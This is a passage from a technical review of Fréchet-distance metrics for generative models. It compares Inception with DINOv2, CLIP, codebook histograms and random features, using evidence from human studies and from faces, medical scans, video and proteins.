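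The results on faces don't support the claim about diffusion models. The test included only one diffusion model, LDM, and its FID was 8.11 instead of the published 4.98, so it may not have run at its best. The most realistic faces came from a GAN, StyleNAT, which also had the best FID.

The study tested 17 scores, including KID, precision and density. On datasets other than CIFAR-10, none of the common scores correlated strongly with the error rate when computed on Inception features. A strong correlation here is one that is statistically significant and at least 0.5 in absolute value.

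### Could variety explain the mismatch?

FID also depends on variety, while the participants judged only realism. A generator of realistic but repetitive pictures should get a worse FID than the participants' error rate suggests, so the mismatch might not be a flaw in FID.

To check, Stein and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score. It starts from a table K of the similarities between every pair of n images, with 1 for an image compared with itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

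$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score estimates the number of effectively different images in a set. It is 1 for n identical images, where one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and n for n images with no similarity to each other, where every eigenvalue is 1/n. The score was computed separately for each ImageNet class, using DINOv2 features.

Differences in variety didn't explain the FIDs. GigaGAN had a better FID than most diffusion models, although its variety within classes was much further from that of the training photographs than most of theirs was. The strongly guided DiT is the exception, because its pictures within a class were visibly alike and some penalty was fair, even though it fooled people most often. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features also ranked it below the ordinary DiT, though still among the better generators.

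An average of 13 people judged each real image, and their errors were not related to how rare the image was. This suggests that participants were not mistaking unusual photographs for fakes, which would have counted against generators with a wide range of outputs.

### What each network learns to keep

A network can discard whatever its training task doesn't need, so networks trained on different tasks should respond to different changes in an image. Stein and colleagues compared nine such networks. For most, they also drew heatmaps of the image areas that most influence the Fréchet distance, using the same method that had highlighted seat belts for Inception.

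| Network | Training task | Training images | Most influential areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Name the object, from 1,000 classes | About 1.2 million | The object it predicts; in portraits, usually not the face |
| SwAV | Put two altered views of a picture in the same cluster | ImageNet | Similar to the classifiers |
| CLIP | Match a picture with its caption | About a billion, with captions | A few main objects, such as the eyes and lips, or the bed |
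| DINOv2 | Predict the features of one view of a picture from another view | 142 million | The whole picture, with some emphasis on the main objects |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | ImageNet | Textures and shapes across the picture |

These differences make sense given the training. Captions might mention a dog on a sofa but rarely the weave of the cushions, so CLIP's training does little to make it encode the weave. MAE is trained to reconstruct missing parts of an image, which requires encoding such detail. DINOv2 is trained without labels or captions that indicate which object matters. ConvNeXt, a newer network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had heatmaps similar to Inception's, so more classes didn't broaden the classifiers' narrow focus. The heatmaps are weak evidence, though, because the researchers interpreted them by eye.

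The correlations with human error rates are better evidence. DINOv2, MAE and a large CLIP model all agreed with people far better than Inception, while SwAV and a smaller CLIP model did poorly. DreamSim, which combines three networks and adjusts them to match human judgements of similarity, did well except on ImageNet. Stein and colleagues recommend the large DINOv2 network ViT-L/14. On one older graphics card, it takes about 15 minutes to embed 50,000 images, compared with 4 minutes for the next smaller one, which agreed with people almost as well.

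They also found that the choice of network mattered much more than the choice of distance. On any given set of features, the Fréchet distance and KID's polynomial kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically. This weakens the case for the many proposals that keep Inception and change the distance.

The networks ranked differently in a further test on pairs of distorted patches from the study that produced LPIPS, where MAE and a similar network, data2vec, agreed best with people's choices. Judging which of two distorted patches is closer to an original seems to need fine detail, whereas spotting a fake photograph probably depends more on whether the objects make sense.

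The main weakness of the case for DINOv2 is that the researchers chose it from nine networks using the same human answers they then cite as evidence for it, and each dataset had only 8 to 13 generators. A network chosen this way usually looks somewhat better than it is, so results on other images and from other raters matter.

The idea of using networks trained without labels is older than this study. In *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation* (2021), Morozov, Voynov and Babenko compared GANs on datasets other than ImageNet and found that self-supervised SwAV features gave a more reasonable ranking than classifier features, for FID as well as for precision and recall. Later results with human judges suggest that they were right about classifiers but that SwAV was not the best substitute.

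### CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel

Text-to-image models produce scenes that ImageNet's 1,000 classes describe badly, which is one reason Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed CMMD (CLIP maximum mean discrepancy). It replaces both parts of FID, using CLIP embeddings instead of Inception's and a kernel distance instead of the Fréchet distance. It combines the same three averages as KID, multiplied by 1,000 to make the values easier to read, but measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel,

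$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

with σ = 10.

One test damaged images from Muse, a text-to-image model, without adding obvious noise or blur. It encoded each image as a grid of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of visual patterns, replaced each token with a random one with probability 0.2, and decoded the result. The images became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD correctly worsened, rising from 0.721 to 1.190.

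The random tokens may have added clutter that brought tidy generated pictures closer to the busy COCO photographs in the reference set. That can't be the whole explanation, because FID also improved at first when the researchers damaged the COCO photographs and compared them with the originals.

FID also got worse as Muse refined its images. Muse normally takes 24 steps to generate a small image and 8 to enlarge it. Cutting these to 20 and 3 made the images rougher but improved FID from 21.40 to 18.42. KID also improved, from 0.0105 to 0.0080, while CMMD got worse, from 0.721 to 0.951.

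Jayasumana and colleagues had three raters compare a pair of images for each of 1,633 prompts. They generated both images in a pair from the same random seeds so that the content matched. A majority of raters preferred the finished image for 92.5% of the prompts and the rougher one for 6.9%.

That is a clear failure of FID, but a narrow test of CMMD. It compares two versions of one model, chosen because FID was known to misrank them, and it doesn't show how CMMD ranks different models. CMMD also changes both the network and the formula, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Stein and colleagues found that the choice of formula hardly matters, which suggests that the network made the difference.

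The value of σ points the same way. In theory a Gaussian kernel responds to every difference between two distributions, but CLIP embeddings normally have length 1, so two of them can't be more than 2 apart. If CMMD uses them in that form, the exponent always lies between −0.02 and 0. In that range e^(−t) is almost exactly 1 − t, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CMMD} \approx \frac{1000}{\sigma^2}\,\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 = 10\,\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2$$

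CMMD would then be little more than the distance between the two mean embeddings, with almost no information about spread. This would fit Jayasumana and colleagues' observation that changing σ makes little difference to the trends, since it would only rescale the result. CMMD could also miss a loss of variety that leaves the mean unchanged.

CMMD does have practical advantages over FID. Its estimate for Stable Diffusion was consistent even on small samples, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 images. With 30,000 images, the kernel distance took 0.07 seconds to compute and the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds.

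### Two panels of people, two rankings

Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), asked which extractors can be trusted and arrived at a set of six instead of a single winner. (This is not the group behind FD-loss, whose first author is also called Yang.)

They began with twelve networks and removed those whose distances they could improve just by selecting images. To find these, they repeated the class-matching selection of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues on StyleGAN2 faces. The selection improved FID by 5.7%. It improved the distances for Swin, DeiT and ResMLP, which were also trained on ImageNet labels, by between 1.6% and 3.8%. The distances for the other eight networks stayed the same or rose slightly.

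This test is rather lenient because the selection targeted Inception's classes, not the other networks' weak points. Three ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt, RepVGG and ViT) passed it. Yang and colleagues then dropped networks whose features nearly duplicated another's, which left these three classifiers plus SwAV, CLIP and the self-supervised network MoCo-ViT. With all six, StyleGAN-XL ranked ahead of BigGAN-deep, and BigGAN-deep ahead of BigGAN.

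To average over networks, they replaced the Fréchet distance with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let K be the table of similarities among n real images and L the table for n generated ones. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LHLH)}}$$

where multiplying by H subtracts the averages of the rows and columns. The result can't exceed 1, whichever network supplies the features, and it was stable with only 5,000 images. But CKA compares the two tables entry by entry, so it pairs the first real image with the first generated one, and so on. Two unrelated sets of images have no natural pairing, and putting the generated images in a different order changes the score without changing the set.

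They tested the system on 100 people, who judged how photorealistic the images looked. On ImageNet, CKA and FID both followed these ratings closely. The main exception was a GAN called C-ICGAN, for which FID was much too favourable. StyleGAN-XL and DiT tied at 67%, a result that conflicts with the study by Stein and colleagues, in which StyleGAN-XL had the lowest error rate of all. The table compares six generators that both studies tested:

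| Generator | Published FID | Photorealism, Yang and colleagues | Error rate, Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 2.27 | 67% | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | 67% | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | 3.45 | 65% | 21.2% |
| Guided ADM | 4.59 | 57% | 24.8% |
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 55% | 15.8% |
| ADM | 10.94 | 45% | 26.6% |

The two panels' rankings are essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.1), and FID agrees almost perfectly with one of them. So whether FID matches human judgement on ImageNet depends on which people judged the images and what question they were asked.

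Stein and colleagues criticise the other study because its raters had no practice and no knowledge of the training set, and because "photorealistic" is a vague standard. In a second task, the raters compared whole sets of pictures, where one bad picture can decide the answer. These are good reasons to trust the real-or-fake test more, but that test is also biased. Raters are told the right answer after every image, so they can learn a generator's telltale flaws, and a generator with one small, regular artefact may score worse than the overall quality of its pictures warrants.

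The two studies do agree about Projected GAN on faces. Its FID was better than StyleGAN2's (3.39 against 3.66), but Yang and colleagues' raters preferred StyleGAN2 by 55% to 45% in a direct comparison. Stein and colleagues measured an error rate of 12.0% for Projected GAN and 21.5% for StyleGAN2-ADA.

### Codes instead of features

DINOv2 and CLIP learned to recognise what a picture contains, which may have taught them to ignore blur or a broken texture. Jia and colleagues therefore use an image tokenizer called TiTok, which compresses each picture into 128 codes from a list of 4,096. A decoder must be able to rebuild the picture from these codes, so they have to carry appearance as well as content.

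Their Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD) counts how often each code occurs in the real set and in the generated set, and compares the two lists of frequencies h_r and h_g:

$$\mathrm{CHD}_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_v\Big(\sqrt{h_r(v)}-\sqrt{h_g(v)}\Big)^2}$$

The first part of CHD is 0 if the code frequencies agree and 1 if the two sets of images have no codes in common. If there were only two codes, split 50/50 in real images and 80/20 in generated ones, it would be about 0.23. The second part does the same for pairs of neighbouring codes, and CHD is the average of the two. Pairs are needed because single counts don't show which codes appear together. If every real image were half code A and half code B, while half the generated images were all A and the other half all B, the single counts would match exactly. The second part is harder to interpret, since TiTok's codes form a sequence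 and don't correspond to places in the picture.

CHD becomes stable at about 1,000 images, while FID needs more than 10,000. Jia and colleagues compared CHD with other distances on two collections of human ratings. They used ten sets of images from HPDv3, one of them real photographs, and six from AGIQA, all generated. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

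| Score | HPDv3 | AGIQA, as published | AGIQA, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Fréchet distance, CLIP | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| CMMD | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| CHD | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The last column gives rank correlations recalculated from the ratings and scores in the paper's own table for the six AGIQA generators. The published correlations don't match that table, so the correlations, the table or both must contain errors. FID beats both DINOv2 and CMMD in the published column but loses to both in the recalculated one. With six generators, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The HPDv3 column is more reliable, since most of its correlations can be reproduced from the published scores. It supports DINOv2 over Inception with a different set of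 generators and raters, but it doesn't support either of the CLIP-based distances.

CHD comes out best in all three columns, but only its inventors have run this comparison, on 16 sets of images. They also propose a score for single images, the Code Mixture Model Score (CMMS). They replace a share p of the codes of ImageNet photographs with random ones and train a small network to predict the resulting quality, which they define as e^(−20p). This gives 0.37 for 5% corruption and 0.14 for 10%. The training uses no human ratings, but the researchers chose the constant 20 because it agreed best with human judgement among the values they tried.

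CMMS picked the image people preferred in 71.5% of pairs on AGIQA and 61.3% on HPDv3, more often than the other automatic scores in the test. It can't detect a lack of variety, because it scores each image separately.

### Should Inception be replaced?

Stein and colleagues call for replacing Inception-v3 in every image score. One practical difficulty is that distances from different networks aren't on a common scale, and rescaling them doesn't make them comparable. In tests by Yang and colleagues, BigGAN-deep scored better than BigGAN on both MoCo-ViT and CLIP features, but its Fréchet distance was 64% lower on MoCo-ViT features (85.83 versus 238.78) and only 4% lower on CLIP features (3.22 versus 3.35).

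The DINOv2 distance depends on which version of the network is used. *GPIC* (2026) computed it with four sizes of DINOv2, each with and without register tokens, which are extra inputs that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the three smaller sizes, registers consistently lowered the distance because they changed the range and variance of the features. *GPIC* uses the large network without registers, while Vashist and colleagues use the giant one. Scores on DINOv3, Meta's 2025 successor, would presumably be on another scale. A new standard would need to specify the exact network and processing, as the field did with Inception.

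Other networks also have weaknesses. A network trained on captions might favour images that look like illustrations of a prompt, with the named objects in clear view and little else. The HPDv3 results hint at this. Both CLIP-based distances placed images from Stable Diffusion 3 closer to the reference set than real photographs were (0.049 against 0.050 for CMMD), although people rated the photographs far higher (11.48 against 5.31). FID ranked the photographs first. DINOv2 gave a similarly wrong ranking with a different generator, Infinity. *M3-Score* (2026) adds that CLIP was trained on natural images, which is a problem for medical scans.

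A better network is also no longer an independent measure once generators build on it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) compares its sampling method with rivals in nine settings. The method wins all nine by the DINOv2 distance and eight by CMMD. The exception involves SeFi-Image, a model that generates images in a space built on DINOv2 features, and the paper treats CMMD as the more independent score there. ImageNet-trained discriminators raise the same concern for FID. The problem will probably grow, since many recent generators use DINOv2 in some form. The FD-loss experiments also showed that a generator trained directly on the DINOv2 distance can improve much less on CLIP features than on DINOv2 features.

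Continuity with published results is a weaker reason to keep using FID than it seems. Researchers can't convert nine years of published FIDs into another score, but they can recompute scores for any generator whose images or weights are public. Stein and colleagues released all their images for this purpose. Yang and colleagues, the FD-loss group, generated new images from the official versions of recent models and scored them all with the same code.

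The best reason to stop relying on FID alone is that it no longer separates the leading ImageNet generators. Vashist and colleagues scored two generators, pMF-H and JiT-H, each further trained with FD-loss in two ways:

| Generator | Trained on the features of | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | Precision, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | Inception-v3 | 0.39 | 68.44 | 0.53 |
| pMF-H | SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.43 | 35.88 | 0.64 |
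| JiT-H | Inception-v3 | 0.39 | 124.22 | 0.46 |
| JiT-H | SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.43 | 51.90 | 0.62 |

The versions of pMF-H and JiT-H trained on Inception features alone have slightly better FIDs than the other two versions, but FID doesn't distinguish pMF-H from JiT-H. The DINOv2 distance reverses the order of the two versions of each model. It is also larger for JiT-H than for pMF-H, by a factor of 1.8 for the versions trained on Inception features alone and 1.4 for the other two. The DINOv2 distance is more credible here because none of these versions had trained on DINOv2.

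### What papers report in 2026

Papers have added new scores without dropping the old ones. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) calls FID, the Inception Score, precision and recall the standard metrics, computes them against the same reference images as a 2021 paper, and adds a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* compares methods by FID and KID and repeats the comparison with DINOv2 and CMMD in an appendix, noting that Inception features can disagree with human judgement. The FD-loss paper reports the four standard scores alongside its average over six networks, which Gao and colleagues have since adopted.

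Text-to-image papers tend to use a different mix of metrics, because they also have to check whether an image matches its prompt. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports FID and CMMD alongside CLIP Score, which measures how close an image's embedding is to its prompt's, and ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences.

Reporting several scores is a sensible response to the evidence, but it leaves authors some freedom to emphasise whichever one favours their model, and readers still have to choose between FID and the DINOv2 distance when the two disagree. For photographs, studies of human judgement mostly favour DINOv2, unless the generator was built or trained on DINOv2 features.

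## Does the method work on faces, medical scans, video and other data?

The evidence in favour of DINOv2 and most of the evidence about FID come from photographs. Researchers also compute Fréchet distances on X-rays, microscope slides, video clips and protein structures, which are very different from the pictures in ImageNet. Switching to a feature extractor trained on the same kind of data sometimes helps, but not reliably, because the task a network learned affects its features at least as much as the images it learned from.

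### Faces, one change at a time

Real photographs can't show how much a hat affects the score, because people in hats also differ from other people in age, hair and background. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024), in *F?D*, therefore made pairs of artificial faces that differ in only one attribute, as nearly as possible. They started with 1,427 StyleGAN2 faces, all with light skin and short hair and without hats, glasses, beards, make-up or frowns. They then edited every face to make a second version for each of eight attributes.

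From these pairs they built two sets of faces and varied how much more common the attribute was in one set than in the other, from 0% to 100%. They computed the Fréchet distance between the sets in six feature spaces, using 1,000 pairs at a time. In a separate test on real photographs, they blurred one region at a time, such as the eyes or the hair.

| Feature extractor | What it learned to do | Strong response | Weak response |
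|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Name ImageNet objects | Hats | Skin texture, face shape, expression, blurred eyes |
| SwAV, ImageNet | Match two views of a picture | Hats | The same, and blurred nose and mouth |
| SwAV, faces | Match two views of a face photograph | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| FairFace | Classify race, age and gender | Hair length, skin tone, skin texture, accessories | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
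| ArcFace | Recognise the same person | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories, blurred eyes, nose and mouth | Hair length |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | Every attribute and region tested | None |

Training on faces removed the excessive sensitivity to hats, but two of the three face networks still barely responded when the eyes and mouth were blurred. The training tasks probably explain this. Hair length helps predict gender, so FairFace's features retain it, while a network that has to recognise someone after a haircut does better to discard it.

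Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend CLIP because it responded to every change they tested. But they collected no human judgements, so they didn't show that CLIP weights those changes as people would. In a study by Stein and colleagues, where people judged whether images were real or fake, a small CLIP network agreed poorly with them. Kabra and Balakrishnan's edited pairs of faces were also imperfect, since changing one attribute of a generated face tends to change others slightly.

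### Do networks trained on medical images do better?

For medical scans, the usual replacement for ImageNet has been RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million labelled CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*. They trained StyleGAN2 four times each on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI, once normally and once with each of three techniques for training GANs on little data (ADA, APA and DiffAugment).

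For each of the sixteen generators, five specialists with medical degrees looked at ten real and ten generated images, guessed which were real, and rated their realism from 1 to 3. Three radiologists also ranked the four chest X-ray generators.

Woodland and colleagues then computed Fréchet distances with eleven extractors. Eight came from four network designs, each trained once on ImageNet and once on RadImageNet, so that only the training data differed within each pair. The other three extractors were trained only on ImageNet. To put the distances on a common scale, the researchers divided each one by the distance between two halves of the real images.

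The table gives the results for the two versions of Inception-v3. The realism gap is the average rating of the real images minus that of the generated images. Lower is better in every column.

| Training method | X-ray: radiologists' rank | X-ray: ImageNet | X-ray: RadImageNet | Liver: realism gap | Liver: ImageNet | Liver: RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAugment | 1 | 7.68 | 280 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 4.67 |
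| ADA | 2 | 8.90 | 660 | 0.52 | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| Plain | 3 | 12.53 | 140 | 0.68 | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| APA | 4 | 17.58 | 280 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 2.22 |

All seven ImageNet-trained extractors ranked the X-ray generators in the same order as the radiologists. The four extractors trained on RadImageNet produced four different orders, all with ADA last or joint last. The RadImageNet version of Inception-v3 ranked the generator with plain training first, although a chest radiologist found obviously distorted anatomy in several of that generator's images.

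RadImageNet contains no chest X-rays, which might explain the failure on them. But it contains about 300,000 CT scans, and the Inception-v3 trained on it still ranked the specialists' favourite last on liver CT. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to detect disease respond mainly to small areas of a scan, which makes them poorly suited to assessing the whole image. They also point out that all of RadImageNet came from one radiology facility.

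This is good evidence that medical training can make the score worse, but weaker evidence that ImageNet features are reliable on scans. Each generator's images received only 50 real-or-fake guesses. The paper calls the correlation between the SwAV distance and the realism gap significant, but its p-value is 0.064, above the paper's own threshold of 0.05. On brain MRI, the specialists could hardly tell real images from generated ones, and the ImageNet extractors disagreed with each other. *M3-Score* cautiously concludes from this study that medical pretraining is not enough and that each medical encoder needs its own test.

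### Judging scans by their usefulness

Medical researchers often want to use generated scans to train other programs, so several studies have tested whether the distance predicts how useful the scans are for training rather than how realistic they are.

Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, compared six programs that translate one kind of scan into another, such as MRI into CT. They measured how well a segmentation model, which outlines organs or tumours, worked on the translated scans. A good distance should fall as segmentation improves. The average correlation between distance and segmentation performance was −0.70 with RadImageNet features and −0.34 for FID, leaving out one small dataset on which every correlation was low. On spine scans, the program with the best FID had the worst segmentation result, and its translated scans had visibly lost the structure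 of the bones.

When doctors judge the images, the same paper's results match those of Woodland and colleagues. Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated the realism of 90 generated mammograms, which fell into six groups by dataset and viewing angle. Both distances tended to be larger for the groups rated more realistic, especially the RadImageNet distance. Six groups are too few to put much weight on the exact correlations. Still, this finding is compatible with the segmentation result if segmentation depends on the local patterns that RadImageNet features emphasise, while a doctor's impression depends more on the whole picture.

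Konz and colleagues propose the Fréchet Radiomic Distance, which replaces the trained network with 464 hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture that radiology researchers already use for diagnosis. Its correlation with the mammogram ratings was about −0.65, in the right direction. The measurements also perfectly separated breast MRI scans made on two manufacturers' machines, a difference that radiologists find hard to see, while ImageNet and RadImageNet features did no better than guessing. This sensitivity to the scanner is useful for checking whether a diagnostic program will work on a new machine, but it could give a worse score to a generator whose images look right to doctors.

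Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that no extractor predicted how useful generated retinal images were as training data, not even RETFound, a network trained on retinal photographs. They made 24 variants of three generators by saving a GAN at ten points in its training and running two diffusion models with different numbers of steps. They scored the variants with seven distances, including one based on RETFound, then added the generated images to the training data of glaucoma classifiers or retinal-layer segmentation models and tested those models on real images.

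The seven distances mostly ranked the variants alike, but the ranking didn't match how much the images helped train classifiers. As the GAN's FID fell from 176 to 17 over the ten variants, the classifiers trained with its images tended to get worse. The rank correlation between distance and classifier performance was 0.69 for FID and 0.64 for RETFound, while a perfect distance would have a correlation of −1. For the diffusion models the correlations were weak and not significant, although with seven variants each, only a very strong correlation could have been significant. Wu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they suggest that the better-looking images may have been less varied, may have included too few hard cases, or may not always have matched their labels.

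Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, reached a more favourable view of medical networks using a different approach. They trained generators with Yang and colleagues' FD-loss, trying several extractors. They then used the generated scans to train tumour segmentation models, which they tested on patients not in the training data. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true tumour areas (100 is perfect).

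| Features used in FD-loss | Liver CT, first dataset | Liver CT, second dataset | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No FD-loss) | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 44.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Inception-v3, RadImageNet | 47.2 | 52.4 | 63.3 |
| BiomedCLIP, biomedical pictures and text | 47.7 | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| Self-supervised network trained on CT or brain MRI | 52.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |

The RadImageNet network beat the ImageNet network on one dataset and lost on two, which is consistent with the volatility that Woodland and colleagues saw. The newer medical networks did better than both. They differ from the RadImageNet network in architecture, training data and task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason. If the task mattered, that would fit the face results, since neither of the newer types learned from a fixed list of diseases. An extractor that is useful for training a generator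 may also not be the best one for ranking finished generators.

A more systematic test plants known faults in real images, so it needs neither opinions nor downstream tasks. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (Seyfarth, Frisch et al., 2026) altered real lung CT scans and chest X-rays in 233 settings, with faults including blur, deformed organs, lost variety and copied images. A fault counted as detected if the score rose consistently and by more than it varied between clean sets of scans. No score detected every fault. For the same score and fault, changing the extractor changed the result in 105 of 279 comparisons on CT and 107 of 176 on X-rays. Both CT extractors had been trained on medical scans, so medical training is too broad a criterion for choosing an extractor.

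Medical networks do best on microscope slides. *HistoFID* compared distances between pathology features with a pathologist's ordering of slides altered in stain, focus or compression. The rank correlation was 0.96, and the pathologist and the network chose the same version as most similar in 86% of cases. But ordering versions of the same slide is much easier than ranking generators. *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (2026) reports that pathology networks gave a much wider range of Fréchet distances than Inception-v3 and treats this as a sign that they discriminate better, but the wider range could reflect a larger scale. Its precision figures are more convincing, because three pathology networks all gave a coarse set of generated images lower precision than a fine-tuned set.

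### Digits, speech and networks with random weights

Using an untrained network also avoids the bias that training introduces. Naeem and colleagues found that a network with random weights gave more sensible results than an ImageNet-trained one on handwritten digits, then repeated the comparison on speech. They converted the output of a spoken-digit generator into spectrograms (pictures of the sound's frequencies over time) and embedded these with VGG-16.

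The generated speech was of poor quality but included a variety of digits. VGG-16 trained on ImageNet gave it a recall of 0.029 and a coverage of 0.020, as if it had almost no variety. The same network with random weights gave a recall of 0.572 and a coverage of 0.653.

A network with random weights can be useful largely because of its structure. Its filters still respond to local patterns, and averaging their responses gives different embeddings for most different images. Training makes the features more sensitive to differences between ImageNet's objects and less sensitive to other differences, which may not suit spectrograms. For example, a slight flaw shared by all the generated spectrograms could move them all away from the real ones in the trained features. Coverage would then be near zero, however many different digits the generator could produce.

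The evidence for this explanation is weak. The random network's embeddings were far shorter than the trained network's, so the comparison changes both training and embedding length, and nobody knows the correct recall.

Lee and colleagues later found that, when compared using random features, the real faces nearest to a generated one had similar colours and brightness but varied in age, gender and background. In their test with damaged photographs, a random Swin network gave a mild change of colours a distance 13 times as large as replacing three quarters of the photographs with pictures from other datasets. The trained Inception-v3 gave the replacement the larger distance.

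They also sorted StyleGAN2's unusual faces into two groups and mixed each into a set of real photographs. One group had unrecognisable faces or body parts, and the other had acceptable faces with vivid colours around them. The distance was larger for the first group when measured with trained features, but larger for the second when measured with any of the random networks.

Random and trained features gave the same ranking for four of five pairs of generators, including a pair trained on Pokémon cartoons. The exception was BigGAN and a diffusion model, ADM-U. ADM-U scored better than BigGAN only with trained features. That ranking matches a study by Stein and colleagues, in which people mistook images from a guided version of ADM-U for real ones more often than images from BigGAN.

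The random weights add some noise. With convolutional networks, the standard deviation over five sets of random weights reached nearly half the average distance, although the ranking of two generators never changed. Distances from transformer networks varied much less. Lee and colleagues recommend using random features alongside trained ones. For photographs, that seems better than replacing the trained features.

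### Video and the cost of flicker

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies FID's formula to video clips. Its features come from I3D, a network trained to name the action in clips from the Kinetics-400 dataset. Naming an action often doesn't require watching the motion. For example, a saxophone in the picture is enough to identify "playing saxophone" (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, 2024).

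They measured the consequence by distorting real videos in two ways. One version applied the same warp or blur to every frame of a clip. The other drew a new distortion of the same strength for each frame, which makes the clip flicker. The frames were equally damaged in both versions, and frame-level FID differed by at most about 1%.

| Videos | FVD, same distortion in every frame | FVD, new distortion in every frame | Increase |
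|---|---|---|---|
| Sky time-lapses | 211 | 286 | 36% |
| Tai chi | 1,017 | 1,201 | 18% |
| Actions (UCF-101) | 1,460 | 1,705 | 17% |
| Actions (Kinetics-400) | 997 | 1,156 | 16% |
| Handling objects (Something-Something) | 595 | 678 | 14% |
| Talking faces | 354 | 367 | 4% |

Ge and colleagues then replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned from unlabelled videos by filling in hidden parts. With warped frames, the increase due to flicker was five times as large as with I3D. To find the reason, they compared two networks of the same size trained on the same videos, one to name actions and the other to fill in hidden parts. Most of the difference came from the training task. Fine-tuning on labelled clips didn't necessarily make the features worse. A version fine-tuned on Something-Something, where clips look alike and only the movement differs, was at least three times as sensitive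 to flicker as one fine-tuned on Kinetics.

A larger increase isn't necessarily better, because the experiment didn't measure how much flicker bothers people. Tests in which FVD ranked videos wrongly are stronger evidence. In one, Ge and colleagues froze generated videos by repeating the first frame sixteen times, then selected 2,048 of 16,384 frozen clips to minimise FVD, much as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had done with faces and FID. For sky videos generated by DIGAN, FVD was 157 for the ordinary moving clips, 231 for the frozen ones and 116 for the selected frozen ones, so it ranked the selected clips above the moving ones even though they had no motion.

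That extreme result occurred only on sky videos, which contain little motion. On the other datasets, selection lowered the frozen clips' FVD by 32% to 47%, but they still scored worse than moving clips. With features from VideoMAE-v2 fine-tuned on Something-Something, on every dataset selection lowered the distance by at most 13% and the frozen clips scored far worse than the moving ones.

The same mistake can occur with ordinary generators. On 128-frame sky videos, a version of the generator StyleGAN-V visibly collapsed into repetitive motion, yet its FVD was better than the original's (173 against 191). With the fine-tuned VideoMAE-v2 features, the collapsed version scored worse than the original (617 against 333).

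*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* splits the distance by direction to explain why the two networks differ. Lee and Kim found the ten directions that a steady blur changes most and the ten that flicker changes most, then measured how much of a flickering set's distance lay along each group. With I3D, 66% lay along the blur directions and 27% along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The groups overlap, so some of the distance can count toward both shares.

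For clips from a real text-to-video generator, about twice as much of the I3D distance again lay along the blur directions as along the other group (29% against 15%). With VideoMAE-v2, each group accounted for just under 10%. Most of this generator's distance from real video therefore lay along neither group, and controlled flicker can't explain it.

### Proteins

Protein FID, which Felix Faltings and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the Fréchet distance to the three-dimensional structures of generated proteins. Researchers usually test whether a generated structure is "designable", meaning that one program can find an amino acid sequence that another program predicts will fold into it. A generator can pass this test by producing mostly alpha helices, which are compact spirals that fold easily, and few beta sheets, which need distant parts of the chain to line up. Protein FID should detect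 this lack of variety. It embeds each structure with ESM3, a network trained on proteins, and reduces each embedding to 32 numbers before computing the distance.

Faltings and colleagues attributed part of the distance between generated and natural proteins to missing beta sheets. Lee and Kim tested this on 467 structures from the generator La-Proteina. Of these, 58% had no beta sheets, but the direction that separates mainly helical proteins from mainly sheet-like ones accounted for only 5.5% of the distance.

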